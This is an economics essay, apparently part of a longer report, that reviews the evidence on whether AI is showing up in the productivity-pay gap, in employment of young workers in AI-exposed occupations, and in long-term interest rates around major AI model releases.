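ITIF (2017), the think tank where Long works, argued for output prices on the grounds that employers pay people according to the value of what they produce, not the cost of what they buy. TheMoneyIllusion's blog post *Pay/productivity gap graphs are nonsense* includes a more damaging point about the price wedge, made by the economist Matthew Rognlie. Since 1973, the prices of net output and of consumer spending in the national accounts have moved almost together. The wedge arises mostly because the institute used a version of the CPI that had risen 15 percent more than the national accounts' own consumer index. The choice of index still matters in recent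 data. Pew Research Center found that median weekly earnings rose by 11 to 22 percent between the end of 1999 and the end of 2025, depending on the index.

Bivens and Mishel defend using typical pay with the example of a firm where five people earn $50,000 each. The firm's income doubles, but four of the workers still earn $50,000 and the fifth now earns $300,000. Average pay has doubled along with productivity, although most of the staff have gained nothing.

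That is a good reason to use typical pay when studying living standards. But the firm in the example still pays all its income to workers, so its output has not decoupled from labor. Anyone monitoring the effects of AI should start with average compensation and output prices, as Feldstein did. On that measure, the American gap appeared only around 2000.

### Does faster productivity growth still raise pay?

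Stansbury and Summers proposed a different test in *Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?*, first released in 2017. They asked whether pay grows faster in periods when productivity grows faster:

pay growth = α + β × productivity growth + effect of unemployment + error

If β is 1, an extra point of productivity growth comes with an extra point of pay growth, which they call strong linkage. If β is 0, pay doesn't respond. They average every variable over three years because firms change pay infrequently and may take time to notice that their workers have become more productive. The equation includes unemployment because a slack labor market weakens workers' bargaining position regardless of productivity.

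Stansbury and Summers found that from 1973 to 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth came with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in average and median compensation, and 0.4 to 0.7 points in compensation for production and nonsupervisory workers. Greenspon and colleagues extended the data to 2019 and estimated 0.6 to 0.8 points for average compensation, 0.5 to 0.7 for the median and 0.3 to 0.9 for production and nonsupervisory workers. The ranges reflect different periods, price indexes and averaging lengths. All the US estimates are clearly above zero, and many are statistically indistinguishable from 1.

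The gap can widen even while faster productivity growth raises pay growth, because α can be negative. Suppose β is 1 and α is −0.8. When productivity grows 1 percent a year, pay grows 0.2 percent, and when productivity grows 2 percent, pay grows 1.2 percent. Pay growth rises by the full point but remains 0.8 points below productivity growth. After forty years, pay has fallen 27 percent behind productivity, the same as in the institute's chart. Greenspon and colleagues compare this to filling a bucket that has a hole in it, where turning up the hose still helps even if the water level barely rises.

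In the institute's own figures, net productivity growth rose from 1.19 percent a year in 1979–1995 to 2.13 percent in 1995–2000, while growth in median compensation rose from 0.07 to 1.09 percent. Pay growth increased slightly more than productivity growth, so the gap kept widening but a little more slowly. Unemployment was also unusually low in the late 1990s, so the regression has to control for it.

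This result counts against the idea that technology caused the gap. If the same innovations had raised productivity and held down pay, the gap should have widened faster when productivity grew faster. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, argues that technology has not yet caused such a gap but might in the future, because future technology may not resemble past technology. AI that replaces workers is the obvious example of a technology that might differ.

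The Economic Policy Institute's *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* argues that small changes to the unemployment variable substantially weaken some of these estimates. Errors in the data can also create a link between productivity and pay where none exists. If a survey undercounts hours by 1 percent, output per hour and average pay per hour both come out about 1 percent too high, which pushes β toward 1.

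### Watching for a change in the response

A widening gap between productivity and pay is a poor warning sign of transformative AI because the gap has been widening for more than forty years. Typical pay fell 3.9 percent relative to productivity between the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the third quarter of 2026. It fell about twice as much, 7.7 percent, in the three years from the end of 2002. Revisions to the data make the gap even less reliable as a signal. The relative fall in pay between the end of 2022 and early 2026 was 2.0 percent in the July 2026 edition of the chart and 2.5 percent in the newer edition.

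A fall in β would be more telling, since it would mean that less of each new productivity gain was reaching workers. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios indicate how large the fall might be. In the substantial scenario, AI raises the average wage by 2.1 percent by 2030, and the fall in the labor share implies that output per worker is about 9 percent higher, so pay rises less than a quarter as much as productivity. This ratio is about the same in the extreme scenario and about 0.4 in the modest one, compared with historical estimates of 0.6 to 0.8 for average compensation.

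One way to look for such a fall is a rolling regression. The analyst estimates β on, say, the latest twenty years of data, moves the window forward a year, estimates it again and watches whether it declines. Another is to add a term that lets β change after a certain date:

pay growth = α + β × productivity growth + δ × (productivity growth after the date) + effect of unemployment + error

A negative δ means the response has weakened. If the analyst searches for the date, Andrews's higher thresholds and the trimming both apply. With annual data since 1948, the search could consider no date later than about 2014.

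Both methods have too few independent observations. Consecutive three-year averages share two of their three years, so a twenty-year window holds fewer than seven separate readings, and the period since ChatGPT's release holds little more than one. Greenspon and colleagues widen their standard errors to allow for the overlap, but no correction can supply the missing data. For example, their break tests on Canadian data found that the relationship between productivity and the pay of hourly workers in five industries changed around 1997 or 2000, but the estimates for the later years were so imprecise that β could have been 0 or 1.

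Greenspon and colleagues' estimates appear to be the latest published, and they end in 2019, so no published test seems to cover the AI era. A rough test is possible with the institute's quarterly chart, whose data from the third quarter of 1981 to the third quarter of 2026 divide into fifteen non-overlapping three-year periods. Regressing growth in typical pay on growth in productivity across these periods, without the control for unemployment, gives a β of 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.1.

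Part of that link is an artifact of the pandemic. In the second quarter of 2020, average pay jumped 5 percent and productivity 3.5 percent, largely because millions of low-paid restaurant and hotel workers lost their jobs and dropped out of both averages. Without the two periods from 2017 to 2023, β is 0.53 and the interval runs from about 0 to 1.1, so the estimate is consistent with either no link or a one-for-one link.

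The most recent period shows no sign of a break. Productivity grew 2.2 percent a year from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. Based on the relationship between productivity and pay in the other fourteen periods, typical pay should have grown 1.2 percent a year, and it grew 1.0 percent. That difference of 0.2 percentage points is smaller than the usual prediction error, which is more than 0.6 points.

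Even a large change in the relationship between productivity and pay could go undetected for years. If the substantial scenario began now, pay growth would be about 1 percentage point a year lower than the old relationship predicts, but predictions of pay at such unusual rates of productivity growth have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The shortfall would still not be statistically significant after three years.

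Data on regions or industries would supply more observations, but the link between productivity and pay is already weaker there. Greenspon and colleagues found a much smaller β for regions of the United States than for the country as a whole, probably because employers in a small, open economy compete for workers with employers elsewhere. Because a low regional β is normal, an analyst would have to show that it had fallen further.

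## Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The labor share and the gap between productivity and pay are averages over the whole economy, so an effect on a few occupations could be too small to notice in them. Payroll records show employment by age and occupation every month. In a large American sample, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while total employment has grown. Economists disagree about how much of this fall AI caused, partly because the market for these jobs may have started to weaken before ChatGPT was released.

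### Why hiring would change first

An employer that needs fewer junior staff can leave vacancies unfilled long before it fires anyone. Suppose employers in an occupation hire 100 people aged 22 every year, and each stays for 40 years. The occupation then has 4,000 workers, 400 of them aged 22 to 25. If employers cut hiring by a fifth, after four years the number of workers in that age group has fallen to 320 and total employment has fallen by just 2 percent, although nobody has lost a job.

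AI may also replace beginners more easily than experienced staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI is better at reproducing the codified knowledge in textbooks and manuals than the tacit knowledge people acquire through practice. In the paper's data, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, but that link is no longer significant after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

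A general hiring slowdown would hit young workers hardest even if AI didn't cause it, so researchers compare young workers in occupations that differ in their exposure to AI.

### How researchers score AI exposure

AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could perform or speed up. The most widely used scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. It starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation, and rates whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do so by itself, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's exposure is the average:

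exposure = sum of task scores / number of tasks

An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 8 score 1, 4 score 0.5 and 8 score 0, has an exposure of 10/20 = 0.5. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of 923 occupations, from 0 for dishwashers to 1 for mathematicians.

These scores measure what AI could do, not what employers use it for, and they don't separate tools that replace workers from tools that help them. The Anthropic Economic Index addresses part of this problem with records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. It estimates how often conversations concern each task, and whether users hand the task over (automation) or work on it with the model (augmentation). But Claude's users may not be typical of workers.

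A harder problem is that exposed occupations also tend to require more education and allow more remote work. No occupation in the least exposed fifth, for example, has a workforce with more than 35 percent college graduates. Anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 would therefore look like an effect of AI exposure.

### The payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into five groups.

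From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). This shortfall was 15 percent in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

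The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm update these results every month in the Canaries Dashboard. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes the dashboard's sample of 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. From then until April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 shrank 3.8 percent a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and grew 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed fifth. Employment of workers of all ages grew 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed fifth.

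Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the dashboard sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The 21-point difference in their employment growth therefore amounts to about 0.9 percent of total employment over three and a half years, which would barely show in aggregate statistics.

More recent figures show weakness beyond exposed jobs. According to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*, employment of workers of all ages was 0.1 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations, and 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 edition of the dashboard gives separate figures for young women and men.

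| Employment growth, ages 22–25, % a year | Women, since November 2022 | Women, past year | Men, since November 2022 | Men, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −4.5 | −5.4 | −2.5 | −3.1 |
| Least exposed fifth | 1.3 | −3.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Difference, points | −5.8 | −1.8 | −5.2 | −4.2 |

Job losses in the most exposed occupations have sped up, but the gap between the most and least exposed occupations has grown more slowly because employment in the least exposed has weakened too, especially for women. This looks more like a generally weak job market for young people than a growing effect of AI. However, the least exposed fifth of occupations had only 6.4 percent of the sample's jobs, so a single year's figure for it may be unreliable.

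Other details fit an effect of AI better. The gap comes from hiring, as the theory predicts, and young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them. Employment also fell most where people use AI for automation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues include automation, augmentation and total use in one regression, an increase of one standard deviation in automation is associated with employment growth about 10 points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. Augmentation has no significant effect on that age group. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most.

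### Weak points in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. They test several rival explanations by adding other occupational characteristics to a regression. The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026, with standard errors in parentheses.

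| Characteristics held constant | Firms present since 2018, points | Firms present since 2021, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Of the three controls, education makes by far the largest difference. With all three, the gap is less than half its original size and no longer statistically significant. Exposed jobs may have declined because the market for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Results for separate groups of occupations don't establish which explanation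 is right. Exposed occupations still did worse where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, but exposure made little difference where more than 70 percent do.

The timing is also ambiguous. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It has since fallen about another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction of the pandemic boom would have stopped at the old level. That is a good argument, but the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It averaged about 5 points a year both before and after, so a test for a trend break at that date would probably find nothing. According to the dashboard's notes, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the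 broadest set of controls, and other factors probably drove the earlier losses.

Earlier versions of the study relied more on comparisons within firms, which show whether a firm's exposed young workers lost ground relative to its other young workers. This rules out the explanation that the exposed workers were simply at struggling companies. The estimated relative decline was 13 percent with data through July 2025. The same economists acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the August revision, that these estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data processing. They now emphasize the simpler 19 percent figure, which needs no model but doesn't account for differences between firms.

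The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national gap. It overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and a fixed set of surviving firms can't show whether young workers found similar jobs at new companies. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points, and differ mainly for education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference.

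### Breaks in unemployment risk

Frank and colleagues use unemployment insurance records instead of payrolls. For each state and month from January 2015 to October 2025, they estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupational group by dividing the number of benefit claimants who last worked in that group by the group's total employment. Workers in AI-exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than workers in jobs such as construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release.

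They also used a Bai-Perron procedure to search for structural breaks in each of five groups of occupations, ranked by exposure.

| Exposure group | Breaks before 2020 | Breaks from 2020 to 2022 | Break in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | May 2017 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | None |
| Second | April 2016, September 2017 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | None |
| Middle | September 2017 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | June 2023 |
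| Fourth | March 2018 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | April 2023 |
| Highest | April 2018 | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 | April 2023 |

Unemployment risk in the more exposed groups leveled off or fell at the 2023 breaks, so these breaks don't mean that conditions were getting worse. They seem to contradict the paper's title because they come after ChatGPT and appear only in those groups, but the procedure gives each regime a constant average, so a series that rises through 2022 and then flattens can show a break when the rise ends.

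The April 2022 breaks don't prove the claim in the paper's title either, because they appear in all five groups. The paper's main result is based on the trend in unemployment risk in exposed occupations, which reached a low in early 2022, rose before ChatGPT's release, and stabilized afterward.

The break dates are less informative than they look because Frank and colleagues required every regime to last at least 12 months. Most of the breaks from 2020 to 2023 are exactly 12 months apart. Because the procedure placed a break in April 2022, it could not place another in November 2022. It also could not report a break in the last year of data, so it offers no evidence about the more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

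Unemployment claims also miss the people most relevant to the Canaries study, because graduates who never get a first job usually can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore examined LinkedIn profiles too, and found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 entered the most exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier classes, a decline that began before ChatGPT's release. Those graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem. Researchers at the New York Fed likewise found that job postings for exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, and that postings for junior and senior positions fell at similar rates.

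### Interest rates as the earlier cause

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, around the time exposed jobs started to deteriorate. In a regression by Frank and colleagues, unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66 percent lower than in an unexposed one when the Fed's policy rate is zero, but only 19 percent lower when the rate is 5 percent. Exposed jobs appear to get much worse after ChatGPT's release if the regression leaves out this relationship, but that effect disappears when it is included.

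The result casts doubt on studies that treat ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment, but it doesn't show that interest rates were the cause. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the policy rate was above 3 percent in only two months before the release, so it is hard to separate the effect of high rates from other changes after it. They also mention other possible causes from the same year, including the end of a pandemic hiring boom in technology and a tax change that made software development more expensive.

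Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers kept widening after interest rates began to fall. It also remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and it barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. That measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

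Frank and colleagues think the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The payroll gap widened gradually instead of jumping in November 2022, and it shrinks when the regression includes education. Both facts would fit a weak job market for all new graduates, but they don't rule out AI as a growing part of the cause after 2023.

### Total employment, Denmark and remote work

The Budget Lab at Yale University has studied whether AI has affected employment as a whole. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that the American labor market had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and that there was no sign of workers disappearing from the occupations at greatest risk. The lab's 2026 studies, one of which adjusts for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations, again found no link between exposure to AI and total employment.

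Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that AI has not caused widespread job losses, but they object that the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey the Budget Lab uses, includes too few people of each age in each occupation to detect what they found. Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed reached a similar conclusion in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. They found that AI exposure correlated with falling employment only among younger workers, which implies at most a slight effect on the national unemployment rate.

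Evidence from Denmark is a more serious challenge because the data include which workplaces encourage AI use. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age and exposure as in the American data, but employment changed in much the same way at firms that encouraged staff to use AI and at firms that didn't. If AI were reducing demand for young workers, the firms that promote it should be the first to hire fewer of them. Their latest survey also found that almost all workers used chatbots where their workplace supported it, with no measurable effect on earnings.

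Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that such comparisons can miss an effect. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway, employees may use it without encouragement, and a firm may cut hiring because it expects to use AI later. A firm without AI might also lose business to rivals that have it, so both could hire fewer young people. In the United States, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum found that junior employment did fall at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that didn't. But Frank and colleagues note that junior employment in those data had begun to lag behind senior employment by mid-2022.

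Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler offer remote work as an alternative explanation. Beginners learn from the people around them, so they may be worth less to an employer whose experienced staff work from home. Lambert and Schindler found that the junior share of new hires fell in AI-exposed jobs, but that the jobs' suitability for remote work accounted for the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. Accounting for remote work reduced the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The pattern also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, including AI-exposed ones such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring.

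The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job postings and define junior workers by the seniority of their role, while the ADP study defines them by age. The effects of remote work are also hard to separate from those of AI, because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. But remote work spread in 2020, so it could by itself explain a gap that was still widening in 2026 only if its effects were very slow.

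### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the report named AI as a possible cause.

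The estimate shows that weak hiring extends well beyond the firms in the ADP sample. In that sample, employment in the most exposed occupations grew about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, partly because firms that survive for years tend to grow faster than average. The contrast with other jobs also makes a uniform national slowdown an unlikely explanation. But higher interest rates, a correction after the pandemic hiring boom and a weak market for graduates could have reduced white-collar hiring in particular. The 1.5 million figure is the difference between actual employment and a projection, so it includes any effects they had.

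The estimated shortfall also depends heavily on the projection. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the economist Gad Levanon had earlier counted twice as many missing jobs by assuming that employment in finance, information and business services would keep growing at its 2015–2019 rate of 1.9 percent a year. Three million jobs was about 8 percent of the projected total. An assumed growth rate of 1.4 percent would have reduced his shortfall to about 1.8 million, with no change in the number of people at work.

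## Long-term interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Bond prices depend partly on what investors expect, so unlike payroll records, they could move before AI has any visible effect on output or jobs. Standard theory predicts that investors who expected transformative AI would push long-term real interest rates far above today's level. But US yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models, and some newer theories predict that transformative AI would lower rates.

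### Why a bond yield could move first

A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. The US Treasury sells bonds called TIPS whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly. These yields change every trading day, and no agency revises them later. An investor who foresees a change in rates before others do can profit by trading on it, and that trading moves bond prices.

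In *Basil Halperin*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, the economist Halperin complains that no prediction market lets people bet on the arrival of advanced AI decades ahead. Users of forecasting sites such as Metaculus have no financial incentive to update old forecasts.

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Faster growth could raise companies' profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. Human extinction would make shares worthless. The profits from AI could also go to companies that are not publicly traded or to a government that seized the technology.

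### Deriving the interest rate relation

Suppose a person consumes C0 this year and C1 next year and can lend money at a real interest rate r. In a year when the person consumes C, an extra dollar of consumption is worth C^−γ to them, where γ is risk aversion. The higher γ is, the faster an extra dollar loses value as the person gets richer. Impatience, ρ, multiplies the value of next year's consumption by e^−ρ. The yearly risk of extinction is δ, so the person survives to collect the loan with probability 1 − δ.

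Lending one more dollar costs C0^−γ today and pays 1 + r dollars next year. The person stops adjusting their savings when the cost equals the expected benefit:

C0^−γ = e^−ρ × (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × E[C1^−γ]

E stands for the expected value. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a normal distribution with mean g and variance v, then E[(C1/C0)^−γ] equals e^(−γg + γ²v/2). Taking logarithms of both sides, and treating r and δ as small, gives

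r = ρ + γg + δ − γ²v/2

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus risk aversion times expected growth, plus the yearly risk of extinction, minus a term for uncertainty about growth. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. People who are unsure how rich they will be save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate.

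With impatience at 1 percent and risk aversion at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent, before the last two terms are included. An extinction risk of 1 percent a year adds 1 percentage point. Ordinary uncertainty about growth, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from year to year, subtracts only 0.02 points through the last term.

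Uncertainty about whether transformative AI will arrive at all matters much more. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that growth will be 10 percent a year for the next thirty years and an 80 percent chance that it will stay at 2 percent. The thirty-year real rate would be about 3.7 percent, rather than the 4.6 percent suggested by expected growth of 3.6 percent, because investors value a bond's payout most if growth stays slow and they are relatively poor, and the bond's price reflects that. Even if growth in the fast case were unlimited, the rate would be less than 3.8 percent, so a 20 percent chance of transformative AI can raise it by at most about 0.74 points in this model.

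### Low rates as evidence against transformative AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this relation to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Their benchmark was growth of 30 percent a year, which would imply a real rate of 31 percent. No real rate in their data had exceeded 5 percent. The American 30-year real yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and in 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

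On this argument, long-term interest rates rise whether people expect AI to bring rapid growth or fear it could cause extinction. There is no direct evidence on how interest rates respond to extinction risk, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

The evidence on growth is better. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compares real interest rates with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years. It measures real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds where these exist. For a larger sample, drawn from a survey covering 89 countries, it subtracts forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates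 rose by between 0.2 and 1 percentage point, with an average of 0.53.

These results support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size under transformative AI. With a slope of 0.53, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would add about 4 points to real rates, half as much as in the example above. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates. The main regressions also exclude cases where forecasters changed their growth expectations by more than half a point between surveys, whereas transformative AI would require a change many times larger.

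The relation is also imprecise for ordinary growth. When expected growth is 2 percent, it predicts a real rate of 3 percent, which is 1.4 points above the actual thirty-year real yield at the end of 2022. That error is almost twice the largest rise that a 20 percent chance of transformative AI could cause. Low yields were therefore good evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth, but not that they thought its chance was negligible.

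Halperin's more recent statements are consistent with this narrower conclusion. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, 2026, he put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He said this was strong evidence against near-term growth of 10 or 30 percent, but that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect from interest rates.

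### What yields did when AI companies released new models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how yields changed around the dates when investors learned something about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

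On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on TIPS fell too. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, so many of the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among nearby releases. They checked whether chance could explain the result with two tests. The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times, and counts how often the random dates give an equally large change. The time-shift test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This allows for patterns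 in the release dates, such as one company rushing a release in response to another's, but it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

They also sorted the releases by the change in Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases, which they treat as good news about the pace of AI progress, and later around the other 13. The p-values in the table are corrected for testing many maturities at once.

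| Releases and test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news, time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news, time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The decline in yields is concentrated around good news. It is significant for those releases and not for the others, which doesn't prove that the two groups differ. A more direct test found that, over the shorter period, yields fell most around the releases where the Metaculus forecast moved earliest (corrected p = 0.003). This relationship is not significant over the longer period.

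The result holds up fairly well under other checks. It doesn't depend on any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out certain sets of two or three releases makes the decline statistically insignificant, but yields still fall. The decline around good news also remains significant at long maturities when the random comparison dates are limited to days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

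Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", object that periods of 31 or 61 days let in too much unrelated news. They used three-day periods around 26 of the same releases. With four bond-market models, they estimated the real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead, excluding the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Those estimates fell by a total of 0.28 points on average around AI releases. This makes unrelated news a less likely explanation, but it isn't independent confirmation because the sample is nearly the same.

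Their figures also show that expected interest rates account for only part of the decline. The TIPS yield for the same five-year span fell by about 0.63 points in total around the releases, more than twice the fall in expected rates. The rest came from a fall in the premium, the extra yield on long-term bonds, which the simple relation leaves out. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, similarly attributes about half of the decline in long-term yields to a fall in this premium.

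### Why good news for AI might lower yields

If the interest rate relation is right, lower yields mean investors came to expect slower growth, a lower risk of extinction or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of more uncertainty. Uncertainty about long-run growth compounds, so it should lower rates more for distant years than for nearer ones, but rates fell by about the same amount across horizons of 10 to 20 years.

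With risk aversion at 2, the average release would have had to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. Progress in AI seems unlikely to make investors that pessimistic about growth.

The alternative is that each release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all 30 releases. Unless this probability rose again between releases, it must have started at 2.93 percent or more, which would have added about three points to real yields that were then below 2 percent. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because a fall in this probability should raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds in the same proportion, but ordinary bonds gained more at maturities of nine years or more.

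Economists have therefore proposed other explanations, in which good news about AI lowers yields even though investors expect faster growth.

Transformative AI could lower safe interest rates if most of the gains go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain little or lose wages. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca that models this case. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

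Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, so if the wealthy expected to become far richer, their reluctance to save would still push rates up. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30 percent a year without most people benefiting. The disagreement is largely about whose expectations set the price of safe bonds. This matters for early warning because if output decouples from labor, most people's incomes will lag behind growth, as Maresca's explanation requires.

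Ricardo Caballero also starts from gains for the rich but emphasizes their saving. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so an AI boom that enriches them increases the supply of savings and lowers interest rates. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone's consumption to fall.

Under both explanations, share prices should rise on good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the releases. This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because share prices are volatile and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies.

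Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, so investors would accept a lower yield on Treasury bonds. But the price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly change around the releases. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell after good news, and the gap between corporate and Treasury yields didn't widen, as it should have if government debt alone had become safer.

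None of these accounts explains why yields did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't bad. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the others. Most of that evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has since stayed above 95 percent.

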